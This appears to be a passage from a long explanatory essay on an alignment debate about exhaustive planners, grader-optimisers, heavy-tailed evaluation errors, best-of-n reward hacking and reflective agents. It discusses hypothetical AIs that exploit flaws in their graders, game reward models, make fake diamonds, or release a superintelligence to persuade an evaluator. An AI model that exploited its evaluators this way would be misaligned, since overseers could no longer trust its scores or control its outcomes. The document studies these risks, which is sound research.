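A planner that meets one chooses it and gets −10. Otherwise it gets 3.44, as before, so the average is $0.632 \times (-10) + 0.368 \times 3.44 \approx -5.06$.

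| Plans considered | Chance of meeting a fooling plan | Average true value without fooling plans | Average true value with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.29 | 2.28 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.44 | −5.06 |

The average peaks at about 2.6, between ten and twenty thousand plans. After that, each extra plan lowers the average, even though checking it uses no resources. Beyond roughly 280,000 plans, the planner would do better to pick one at random.

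The trouble barely shows when this planner considers up to a thousand plans. The two columns differ by a hundredth of a point there, and the trend is upwards.

A planner with a limited search is safer when fooling plans are rare. If one plan in a trillion were a fooling plan, a search of a million plans would be safe for practical purposes. An exhaustive planner scores every plan, so it will find a fooling plan if there is one, however rare such plans are.

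Turner and Baker expect that there is always one, and they sketch how it might arise for three graders:

- A group of people whose abilities have been greatly amplified spends 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce, and then writes down a number. Among the enormous number of plans there is a long series of commands that impairs their thinking, so that they stop early and write down something huge.
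- A formula counts the diamond crystals that a model predicts for a hundred years from now. The top plan may produce a heap of diamonds that lasts only for the day of the count, or exploit a mistake in the model, or make something that the formula miscounts as diamond.
- A learned, human-like concept of diamonds responds more strongly the more diamonds it detects in the predicted future. The top plan fills that future with whatever objects excite the concept most, and these need not be diamonds.

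These are sketches, and nobody has produced the actual plans. As some evidence, Wei Dai noted that people consider few plans and steer away from some lines of thought, yet still fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies fairly often. He inferred that dangerous thoughts are common enough for even a limited search to find them. Turner answered that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win followers, so the cases are a poor guide to what someone would stumble on alone. Wei Dai thought that many such ideas come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner then raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but did not think this affected his case against exhaustive search.

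Wei Dai expects an AI that chooses the highest-scored plan, or comes as close to it as possible, to beat another developer's AI that does not in a fair contest, such as economic competition from equal starting points. Turner thought this was exactly backwards, because the first AI has to spend effort defending its utility function against the plans that its own search turns up. By the same numbers as before, Wei Dai is right when there are no fooling plans, at least if searching uses no resources, since the exhaustive planner gets 6.6 and a rival that considers a thousand plans gets 2.29. When there are fooling plans, the exhaustive planner gets −10.

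### The tail of the errors

Both tables use the same grader for all but one plan in a million. They differ in how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution).

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how much depends on this. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They wrote the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, $S = V + X$, and asked how well the measure and the goal agree among the highest-scoring options.

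With normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and true value falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. In the example above, it is 0.71 across all plans and still about 0.2 among the top one in a million. If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution, where large values are more common, and the true value can only lie between 0 and 1, stricter selection eventually stops raising the true value. With errors that average 0.1, the average true value of the selected plans rises to 0.90 and stays there.

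Large errors are far more common still under a power law. Suppose the chance of an error greater than $x$ is $1/x^3$. One plan in a thousand then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. The best true value among a million plans is only about 5, so the top score consists almost entirely of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that in such cases the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top options, so that selecting more strictly lowers the true value.

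They derive a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors that the share of options selected should be at least $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the minimum share is the top 14%. Taking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, picking one plan out of a thousand requires 0.9999995, which no grader of real-world plans is likely to reach.

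Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related pair of results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which for a variable $X$ means that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

They considered all the options that score above some threshold and then raised the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the average true value of those options falls back to the average of all options. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. (Both results need slightly stronger conditions on the tails than "heavy" and "light".)

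Under the first result, the search ends up wasted, but it does no worse than picking a plan at random. The −10 in the table is worse than random. If the fooling plans were worth 0 on average, the planner with a million plans would get 1.27, and its result would fall towards zero as the search widened. The planner does worse than random only if the errors favour bad plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the errors have the thickest tails for the worst options. The errors average zero at every level of true value, yet increasingly strict selection drives the true value of the selected options down without limit.

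There is some reason to expect a link between high scores and bad plans. Kwa and colleagues mention that an agent's resources are limited, so any effort it spends on raising the error in a plan's score can't go towards the goal. Evaluation-child, for example, does no schoolwork while he is at his blackboard. But this only makes his day worthless, and a catastrophe would need some further cause.

The disagreement about exhaustive search is therefore mostly about a grader's most extreme errors. People who expect graders to make ordinary mistakes will think the planner is overconfident but useful, while people who expect a few enormous mistakes that favour harmful plans will think it is certain to find one.

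### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy. Before looking at the scores, the decision-maker states how true values are likely to be spread (the prior) and how accurate the scores are. Bayes' rule combines these with the scores, and the decision-maker ranks the options by the corrected estimates. If the true values are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the error in a score $s$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

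$$\hat{v} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

In the first table, $\mu = 0$ and both variances are 1, so the correction halves every score. The planner now expects 3.44 from the best of a million plans, which is what it gets on average. But halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the planner carries out the same plan.

The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. If we expect boxes to hold about 45 coins, give or take 5, the formula reduces the 60 to about 49, which ranks that box below the one labelled 50.

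The remedy would work even on the fooling plans if the planner knew about them. Suppose they all score above 10. An ordinary plan has less than one chance in a trillion of scoring that high, so a plan that does is at least a million times as likely to be a fooling plan as an ordinary one. A planner with an accurate model of its errors would reject that plan and take the best of the rest, but one that believed all its errors were normally distributed would halve the plan's score, find that it was still the highest, and carry out the plan.

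Turner and Baker reply that this second planner's correction assumes that the prior and the estimates of accuracy are right. If either has a serious flaw, a wide enough search will find and magnify it. They raise much the same objection to having the grader reject any plan that looks suspicious, since this check becomes part of the grader and has to work on every plan. One reader of the forum post similarly worried that the adjustment only produces new estimates. Another expected the problem to remain serious even for a superintelligence, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

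AIXI already includes the correction. It averages over all the programs that fit its experience, weighted by its prior, so its forecasts are not inflated when judged by that prior. It can still go wrong if the prior gives very little weight to the actual world, or if the reward is not what the designers wanted. No calculation inside AIXI can fix a wrong reward, because the reward is the only standard it has.

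Another commenter on Turner and Baker's essay proposed changing how the planner chooses, rather than the scores. He thought that taking the maximum of uncertain estimates just selects noise, and that good planners use something closer to softmax. Softmax picks each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the plan's score and $T$ sets how random the choice is. Wei Dai replied that softmax will still pick a plan almost every time if its estimated utility is vastly higher than the others'.

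Both are partly right, as the earlier example shows. With a million plans and $T = 1$, softmax gets an average true value of about 1, compared with 3.44 for taking the maximum. Its advantage is that it picks a fooling plan with a score of 10 less than 1% of the time, but it is practically certain to pick one with a score of 30.

### A grader that approves one plan

A correspondent offered Turner a counterexample in which the grader gives 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one extremely specific way, and 0 to every other plan. An exhaustive search then returns that plan without exploiting any error in the grader.

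Turner conceded the point and added that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had raised something similar months earlier. He narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to design an agent that searches all plans in the real world and chooses one that both does what its designers wanted and could not have been specified by them. Even picking five flowers or making ten diamonds would count.

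A list of approved plans is safe because the grader gives every plan not on the list a zero, so it cannot overrate an unfamiliar one. But the search also accomplishes nothing, because the designers have already done the planning. People want a machine to search when they don't know the best plan, and then the grader has to score plans that nobody has examined.

Turner also grants that a safe grader for all plans may exist as a mathematical function, perhaps even one that AIXI could maximise, but he denies that anyone will find it. His claim is therefore about what designers can achieve, and the counterexample does not refute it. The counterexample does refute the stronger claim that exhaustive search goes wrong with every grader.

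### A grader in the head

Another objection to Turner and Baker probably comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on training AI systems from human judgements. He thought they were treating two kinds of grader as one. The first is a thing in the world, such as a person or a computer, which an agent can manipulate by acting on the world. The second is a procedure in the agent's head that sorts plans before the agent acts. He agreed that a plan could still exploit the second kind, but he saw no connection between such exploits and either the open-endedness of the task or the danger of the agent's actions.

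Turner replied that he had meant the second kind throughout, though he did see a connection with open-endedness. More things can happen in an open-ended setting, and the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. He contrasted the real world with Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map. In the real world, a plan could make someone feel compelled to give a ridiculously high rating by playing on their insecurities or reminding them of something traumatic. He thought it was probably much harder to do this by arranging the figures on a Dota 2 map.

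This answers the part of the objection about how many fooling plans there are. How dangerous the plans are depends on what happens when they are carried out. The marks on the blackboard exploit a model in evaluation-child's head, and if he carries out the plan, he loses a day's lessons. If all such plans were like this, the −10 in the table would be closer to 0, and an exhaustive planner would be useless more often than dangerous.

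A footnote to the essay describes a worse plan. Evaluation-child's model of his mother rates plans by their predicted consequences, which can include someone persuading her. Suppose he could write a short program on a school computer that copies a superintelligence onto powerful machines elsewhere, and the superintelligence then tries to persuade his mother to give a high rating. When his model evaluates this plan, the persuasion happens within the prediction, so the model gives a very high rating. When he carries out the plan, he releases the superintelligence in the real world.

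The example requires a very detailed model and a very capable boy. It shows that fooling a grader in the head can involve dangerous acts, but not how often the highest-scored plan would be of this sort.

Christiano also objected more generally that planning against a utility function is an effective technique that people will use and AI systems may learn by themselves. He knew of no safe substitute, and Turner seemed to him to be avoiding the problem by telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. Turner said that he did not want to avoid planning as such, but that he had no method for getting the benefits of search without its risks. He also warned that value-child with bad values "will kill you".

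### Searching harder in practice

Machine translation provides an unusually clean test, because researchers have carried out an exact search over all possible outputs. A translation program gives each candidate sentence a probability, which serves as its score. The usual method, beam search, extends a handful of promising sentences word by word and never scores most of the alternatives. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne published a method guaranteed to find the highest-scoring sentence, and used it to translate a standard set of English sentences into German.

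Beam search missed the top-scored translation in most cases, even when it kept a hundred candidates at a time. For more than half of the sentences, the top-scored translation was empty. Every added word multiplies the probability by a number below one, which gives an empty translation an advantage, and the program had not learned to penalise it enough. The limited search produced usable German partly because it missed the top-scored translations.

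This closely resembles the second table in having a flaw that only a thorough search finds. It is a mild case, though, because an empty translation is harmless and obviously useless.

Later work concerns reward models, programs trained to predict how people would rate a response. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a random search for a high-reward output. The method works like the planner in the two tables, but chooses among responses instead of plans. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls it perhaps the most widely used method for aligning a model's outputs without further training.

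In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as $n$ grows. Asking people to rate tens of thousands of responses would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, selected responses with the small ones, and checked the results against the large one. The score from the large model followed the curve

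$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from the language model's usual ones. That measure, the KL divergence, is about $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ for best-of-n. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The curve rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, so past that point, taking the best of more responses gives a worse response.

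If a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, the results of Kwa and colleagues would lead us to expect the true value to keep rising. The measured value fell instead, so the errors in this experiment evidently did not meet both conditions. However, the experiment used another reward model to measure true value, and people would not necessarily dislike a response on which the two models disagree.

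*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when the number of samples is large, meaning that scores rise without the quality they are meant to measure. It also studies a softened version of best-of-n that, like softmax, lets the user adjust how strongly the score determines the choice. The 2026 review concludes that picking the top-scoring response can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed.

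Researchers have also tried using several graders. A reader of Turner and Baker's essay proposed that the agent look for plans on which differently trained graders agree, though he suspected that a superintelligence would get round this. Turner objected that part of the system would still be trying to trick the rest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several current reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. The paper instead uses a single reward model, without retraining it, and chooses among responses pessimistically. This method relies on the hope that the flaws of actual reward models are not the worst possible.

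Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tail directly. They had two reward models, a small one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, each score 30,000 strings of random words and word fragments. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three cases, but the evidence was ambiguous for Starling on random strings. They take light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors, but they think the errors are probably not independent of quality, so their reassuring theorems may not apply.

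Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran a program that altered a text piece by piece, for a thousand rounds, to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, which they considered small. If a model produced this text 1% of the time and behaved normally otherwise, its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Its KL divergence from normal behaviour would be the same as if it had taken the best of about 1.7 million responses.

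The change is so large because Llama would write the text with a probability of only about $10^{-582}$. Best-of-n sampling would not find it in the lifetime of the universe. A planner that scored every possible text would find it, along with any worse texts that a thousand rounds of small changes had missed.

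## A diamond-maker that improves one plan at a time

In an appendix to his third essay, Turner sketched a planner that works by making small changes, like the program that altered texts to raise Starling's score. It values diamonds, starts with no plan and considers five possible changes at a time. He offered it as a rough design for an agent like value-child, and said that it leaves a lot out. For instance, a real agent would not reason in such a tidy order.

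### The code

This version keeps Turner's steps but uses plainer names and corrects two slips.

```python
def plan():
    current = empty_plan()                     # do nothing
    best = diamond_shard(predict(current))

    while True:
        improved = False
        for change in sample_changes(current, 5):
            candidate = apply(change, current)
            score = diamond_shard(predict(candidate))   # corrected
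            if score > best:
                current, best = candidate, score
                improved = True
                break                          # draw five new changes
        if not improved:
            finished = execute(current)
            if finished:
                return
```

The world model implements `predict`. The agent's concern for diamonds is in `diamond_shard`, which returns a higher number the more diamonds a plan's predicted consequences contain. A learned generator, `sample_changes`, suggests ways to alter the current plan. The agent accepts the first suggestion that raises the number, then asks for five more. When none of the five raises it further, the agent carries out its current plan.

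The line marked "corrected" in Turner's printed code predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the new one. Read literally, the code makes the agent compare the empty plan with itself, so it never finds an improvement and does nothing. The loop also carries out the plan after every batch of five changes, although Turner's code comments show that he wanted the agent to keep improving the plan for as long as it could.

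A plan can include further thinking. Turner mentions one plan to look for diamonds nearby and another to run a different kind of search over one class of plans, such as ways to improve how the agent makes diamonds. The agent can therefore evaluate a line of thought before following it, and Turner's argument about self-deception depends on this.

### Eleven plans

Suppose there are only eleven plans, numbered 0 to 10, and each change moves the agent to the next number up or down. Plan 0 is the empty plan. The predictions are accurate except for plan 10, which would produce nothing.

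| Plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted diamonds | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Actual diamonds | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

Turner's agent moves from plan 0 to 1, 2 and 3. Both neighbours of plan 3 score lower, so it stops there and makes 40 diamonds. An exhaustive planner scores all eleven plans, chooses plan 10 and makes no diamonds. Neither agent chooses plan 7, the best plan.

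The agent might do better if it could make bigger changes. The next table covers moves of up to two or three places, assuming that the agent keeps going until no permitted change helps and that, when several would help, each is equally likely to come up first.

| Largest change | Ends at plan 3 | Ends at plan 7 | Ends at plan 10 | Average actual diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40 |
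| 2 places | 81% | 14% | 5% | 44 |
| 3 places | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Moves of two places are slightly better on average than moves of one. With moves of three, the agent always ends at the error, because a move big enough to take it from plan 3 to plan 6 is also big enough to take it from plan 7 to plan 10.

A common remedy for getting stuck is to start again from a random plan and keep the highest-scoring result. With single steps, a random start leads to plan 7 about 36% of the time and to plan 10 about 14% of the time. The agent will choose plan 10 if even one start leads there, and the chance of that in ten random starts is 77%.

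The agent that moves one place at a time is safe here only because the scores dip between plan 0 and the error. Suppose that the actual numbers of diamonds stay the same but the predictions rise steadily:

| Plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted diamonds | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 75 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |

Now the same agent accepts ten changes in a row. It passes through plan 7, which would have made 80 diamonds, and ends at plan 10, which makes none. Local search does not protect against an error that the agent can reach through a series of apparent improvements. Kwa and colleagues made a thousand rounds of changes to a text and reached only a modest score. This suggests that Starling, the reward model they used, has no such series of improvements near their starting point, but the result covers only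 one reward model and one kind of search.

### Is it a grader-optimiser?

Shah was surprised by the code, which looked to him like an ordinary planner that chooses actions for their consequences. He wrote that the generator and the loop seemed to exist only to find changes that make `diamond_shard` return a high number, and he asked why that did not count as optimising a grader.

Turner answered with an analogy to gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network in the direction that most reduces its error. He argued that this process is very different from picking a network at random from all those with the smallest possible error, even though one could say that its only point is to make the error small. Shah thought random picking was a decent first approximation to gradient descent. Turner disagreed, citing his collaborator Quintin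 Pope's point that a small network can reach a lower error by imitating a larger one than by training directly, so direct training cannot have found the minimum.

The analogy supports Turner's view of how the agent plans, since the code plainly does not search all plans. It is less useful for determining what the agent is trying to achieve than Shah's request for the smallest change that would turn the code into a grader-optimiser. Turner first suggested replacing one function, so that the shard responds to the predicted output of a separate diamond grader instead of the number of diamonds that the world model predicts.

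Shah agreed that the two agents would behave differently. The altered one might look for weaknesses in the grader, while the original would reject that plan because it produces no diamonds. But he pointed out that both choose plans using the output of some predictive process and search equally hard. If the separate grader could also evaluate a plan in enough depth to give a low score to any plan that would trick it, the altered agent might make plenty of diamonds. Shah argued that the altered agent is more dangerous only if its grader is much worse at detecting tricks than the original's world model, which he saw as a question of degree.

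The original code is a values-executor if we classify agents by where the goal sits in their world model, because its goal is in the part that represents diamonds. It would still carry out plan 10 if its search reached that plan. A values-executor with a mistaken world model makes the same choice as a grader-optimiser whenever its search runs into the mistake.

### Candy

Turner thinks values can be quite imperfect, because they steer the search and are not its target. His example is a person who likes candy. On his account, this liking consists of a few thousand small rules that a lifetime of rewards has built into the person's brain. One rule makes him grab candy when he sees it. Another makes getting candy a subgoal if his hunger is above 50, his sugar level is below 6 and candy seems obtainable. A third makes him salivate if he hears the word "candy" while his hunger is above 20.

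If a surgeon deleted the third rule, the man would still like candy in the normal way. His liking would be imperfect, but that would not make him pursue a strange substitute. He would probably also still like candy if the rule applied at a hunger of 14, or if it responded to "sweets" instead. But if the surgeon replaced the concept of candy with that of a flower in every rule, the man would eat flowers when hungry.

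Some flaws do no harm because the situation that triggers them never comes up. Turner imagines a value that takes complete control of him when he sees one particular QR code and is otherwise inactive. He expects his life would turn out much the same. He also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself while he is somewhere else, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the flaw.

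For the same reason, Turner calls it a "type error" to talk of maximising a value. The rules for candy influence what the man does, but they need not produce a number to maximise. A search for whatever made the relevant brain cells fire fastest would probably find a bizarre stimulus rather than candy, even though the man really does like candy.

This account fits the code poorly. `diamond_shard` returns a number, and the loop keeps whichever plan makes it larger. Turner's prose describes many rules that each apply in certain situations, but his code implements a small utility function with a cautious search. The argument about deleted rules applies much more naturally to the prose than to the code.

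Byrnes doubted that only values tolerate small flaws. He argued that a grader could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average their grades, and that it would work much the same if it lost a few patterns. Charles Foster added a qualification, which Turner put in a footnote. If an influence can be active in one situation and not in another, the one designers wanted may be inactive when they need it.

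Another commenter accepted that no single rule matters much but asked about their combined effect. The commenter suggested that as the desire for candy gets stronger, the person might behave normally for a long time and then suddenly favour a plan to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that such sudden changes probably exist and called them a key source of danger. He wanted to learn which alterations cause them. The candy example shows that some alterations are harmless, which refutes the view that any imperfection is fatal, but it gives no way of telling in advance whether a particular alteration is harmless.

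### Choosing what to think about

The agent in the two tables has no defence against errors on its path. Turner's defence is reflection, which lets an agent use its values to decide what to think about next.

Suppose the diamond-maker could spend the next hour imagining, in great detail, a superintelligence arguing for its own creation. The argument would persuade the agent, and it would give an enormous score to the plan of creating the superintelligence. But before it starts, it can evaluate the plan of spending an hour this way. It predicts that it would be deceived and make fewer diamonds, so it gives that plan a score of, say, −1 and works on its method of making diamonds instead.

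Turner thinks reflective agents will do this whatever they value, because being fooled interferes with almost any goal. They will still make mistakes, and the optimiser's curse will still make their chosen plans look somewhat better than they are. He distinguishes a small error of this kind from the largest possible one, which an agent would be unlikely to find without searching for it.

Turner therefore objects to a common way of simplifying the diamond-maker problem. An older formulation gives the agent an unlimited computer and stipulates that it does not reflect on its own thinking. He suspects that these assumptions, which were meant to make the problem easier, make it unsolvable, because the agent must search everything and cannot use reflection to avoid the errors.

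The defence requires the agent to recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it through. In the table, the prediction of 1,000 diamonds is itself the mistake, so the agent can't detect the danger from that prediction alone. It needs some independent sign, such as knowing that plans of this type have misled it before or that the reasoning involves an entity with an interest in persuading it. Turner's example includes a very clear sign, but there might be none if the problem were a subtle flaw in a model of crystal growth.

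Turner answers a related objection in an imagined conversation with Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. The imaginary Soares says that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the curse back. Turner replies that an agent which cares about diamonds will not want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself. The imaginary Soares then says that the AI still has to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner agrees, but he thinks the AI's problem is easier than ours because the AI has various advantages, and he expects it to succeed.

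### An evaluator that rejects the wide search

Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher who discussed these essays with Turner, described more exactly how an agent could distrust its own scores. In his account, the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function, $U_{\text{ideal}}$, that it cannot calculate, so it uses an evaluator, $E$, to approximate this function by rough reasoning. When the agent uses $E$ to evaluate the plan "search very widely and carry out whatever scores highest on $E$", it draws on some knowledge of $E$'s weaknesses to infer that some plans must score very high on $E$ and very low on $U_{\text{ideal}}$. A wide search would probably return one of them, so $E$ gives the plan to search widely a low score.

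In the first table, suppose that the evaluator has not yet looked beyond plan 3. It thinks that the winner of a complete search has a 10% chance of being a real plan worth about 80 diamonds, and is otherwise worthless. It therefore values the complete search at $0.1 \times 80 = 8$, and

$$E(\text{search everything}) = 8 \;<\; E(\text{plan 3}) = 40 \;<\; E(\text{plan 10}) = 1{,}000.$$

The same evaluator rates plan 10 above every other plan but rates searching for it below not searching. Nora could leave her envelope shut for the same reason. Normally, a rational agent's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it expects to make after learning more. Here the two differ because the agent expects its later estimate to be wrong.

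Refusing is much harder after the agent has seen the plan. Suppose it comes across plan 10 by accident and suspects a trick. The plan makes 1,000 diamonds if the prediction is correct and none otherwise. Carrying it out makes more diamonds on average than settling for 40, unless the agent is more than 96% sure it is a trick. If the predicted number were a million, the agent would have to be more than 99.996% sure. An agent that relies on reflection therefore does best to avoid encountering such plans, as Turner recommends.

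Hebbar's account also explains why an agent would want to improve its evaluator. The agent will readily replace $E$ with a new evaluator, $E_2$, if $E$ rates $E_2$ as closer to $U_{\text{ideal}}$.

Turner liked the account but did not think that people contain, or are loyal to, an ideal utility function, though he was unsure whether Hebbar meant to claim this. In his view, people have only a collection of crude rules, or "shards all the way down", and these are enough to explain why someone distrusts a line of thought. The diamond-maker compares two ways of spending the next hour by the diamonds it expects from each, and chooses between them based on its present concern for diamonds.

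Both accounts predict that the agent will refuse the wide search, but they differ when the agent asks whether it has the right values. Hebbar's agent can be wrong about what it ultimately wants, because its beliefs about this may not match $U_{\text{ideal}}$. Turner's agent can judge a proposed change only by the values it has now. That makes his account simpler, and it fits Wei Dai's remark that he does not know what his ideal function would be, but it leaves less room to say that the agent's values have improved.

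### Where the plans come from

Shah did not think that considering two or three plans instead of all of them makes an agent any safer by itself. Those plans are not random, so it matters how the agent came up with them. In the code, `sample_changes` does this, but Turner does not describe how it works. If its first batch included a jump from plan 0 to plan 10, the agent would accept that change as soon as it tried it, and its local search would end in one step.

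Turner answers that an agent's habits of thought develop together with its values. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent years learning about different things. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will have become good at thinking of ways to make them. An agent rewarded for high outputs from a diamond grader will have learned a lot about that grader, and will readily think of studying its code. Turner would be surprised if the diamond-making agent proposed studying the grader's code.

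For the same reason, he corrected his earlier answer about the smallest change to the code. He decided that replacing the shard is not enough, because a real grader-optimiser would also have a different generator.

Shah accepted all this but did not see how it changed the conclusion. If an agent's safety depends on what training rewarded, one has to compare how the two kinds of agent were trained. In his essays, Turner mostly compares their motives and says little about how each agent came to have them.

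Another commenter suggested that several separate features kept the agent safe: a search that stays near its starting point, a generator with good habits, a world model that predicts the agent's own thinking, and a goal that people actually want. An agent can have each of these to different degrees, and he thought that dividing agents sharply into two kinds made it harder to see which features mattered. Turner still saw a natural division. He also doubted that staying near a starting point described the search correctly, since an agent with good values might consider some very unusual and impressive plans. Such an agent cannot rely on short steps for safety, so the generator's habits and the agent's ability to predict its own thinking matter more.

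### Pictures, fakes and impurities

Shah's main objection concerns how the agent comes to value diamonds at all. He agreed that deleting one of the candy rules would do no harm, but he was worried about a different error, in which the trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones. The AI then develops a shard for pictures, which directs its planning as effectively as a diamond shard would have. In the code, changing only what `diamond_shard` counts would produce an agent that gets better and better at making pictures.

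Turner proposes starting with a model that has already learned a great deal about the world and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. He says the method has open questions, but the trainer does not need a grader that can withstand every plan a superintelligence might think of. Shah replied that the trainer still needs to know what the AI has done each time it earns a reward. If it has put a picture of a diamond in front of its camera and the trainer cannot tell, the reward strengthens the wrong value. Judging only the plans that come up in training is a much smaller task than judging all plans, but nobody can redo it once the AI is powerful and has learned to want pictures.

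Turner guessed that he and Shah still disagreed about how hard it is to give an agent the intended values. He rated it moderate to hard, and supposed that Shah would say hard. He thought they would both say it is hard to ensure that the agent then does good things.

The forum discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* develops the same objection with an imaginary material. "Liemonds" are cheap fakes that the AI's concept of a diamond happens to include. The AI can think about other superintelligences, about how to make diamonds, or about how to make liemonds. Because it is reflective, it avoids the first option, where it might be deceived, but it chooses the third because it can make far more liemonds than diamonds for the same effort. It has not fooled itself by its own standards, so reflection gives it no reason to stop.

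A defender of Turner's view asked why such an AI would think of liemonds. Its training rewarded it for diamonds, which strengthened thoughts about how to make them. Liemonds require a different process, and nothing in training made that process attractive. He accepted that the AI could exploit the flaw in its concept, but denied that it necessarily would.

His opponent expected the problem to appear after training. A new environment may make possible a type of liemond that did not exist before, and a capable planner will soon notice it. Training may also fail to discourage the habit of looking for flaws to exploit. Suppose that the AI finds a flaw about every 100 training steps and that the trainers' corrections take about 50 steps to repair it. For those 50 steps, exploiting the flaw is rewarded, which strengthens the habit of trying strange tricks. The correction then changes what the AI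 values without punishing the habit. The defender replied that the habit gains no strength overall while habits of making diamonds keep getting stronger, so it has less and less influence on what the AI does.

Which of them is right depends on details of the training method. The defender's argument is strongest when liemonds are hard to discover by thinking about diamonds, and weaker when thinking about diamonds leads to liemonds by small steps, as in Shah's example of the AI that wonders how many impurities a diamond can contain.

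Suppose each change to the AI's factories replaces 1% of the carbon remaining in each stone with a cheap filler and increases output by 2%. After fifty changes, the factories make about 2.7 times as many stones, but each contains only about 60% of the original carbon. If the AI still counts the stones as diamonds after each change, the number of diamonds it predicts rises every time, as in the second row of predictions. This happens because the AI looks for efficient ways to make what it counts as diamonds, even though it never searches for a flaw in its concept.

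Turner replied that such an agent wants to avoid errors. This helps if the AI has another way to tell what a diamond is, perhaps from what it has learned about crystals, and can notice that the stones are becoming less like diamonds by that standard, but not if its concept of a diamond includes the stones with filler.

Turner resisted describing even this as a search for the designers' errors. He asked whether a child who likes mocha, when he himself likes latte, is searching for ways in which their values differ. An AI that wants paperclips will make plans that are terrible for people who want love, but he would attribute this to its pursuit of power and resources rather than to the optimiser's curse. That seems right as a description of the AI's motives, but the designers would still lose their diamonds.

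### Thinking one's way into danger

Wei Dai's examples of cults and crazy ideologies challenge reflective avoidance in particular, because people are reflective and fall for them anyway. He added that an AI should be compared with a human society rather than with one person. To be as capable as a society, it would have to do about as much searching, and societies come across dangerous ideas often. The AI might also consider stranger thoughts than any person has had, and a larger share of them might be dangerous.

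The planner in the last section had a 63% chance of meeting a plan that would fool it when one plan in a million was of that kind and it considered a million plans. If reflection steers it away from 99 of every 100 such plans, the chance falls to about 1%. But if a smarter version of the planner considers a billion plans, the chance rises to over 99.99%. To stay safe, the planner has to get better at recognising bad lines of thought about as fast as its search expands. Turner expects it to, because a smarter agent also understands itself better. Wei Dai would rather find out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AI systems can at least tell systematically which thoughts are dangerous.

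Tailcalled's example of a boy who dies after asking a friend to operate on his brain shows that there may be little warning. Nobody is trying to deceive him, and reading about the brain does not feel like a dangerous line of thought. His concern for hard work leads him to the plan.

Shah made a similar point about letting an agent with good values become smarter. He thought that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through carelessness. An agent that modifies itself well will have thought beforehand about how a change might affect its values, and it has to learn the skills to do that from somewhere.

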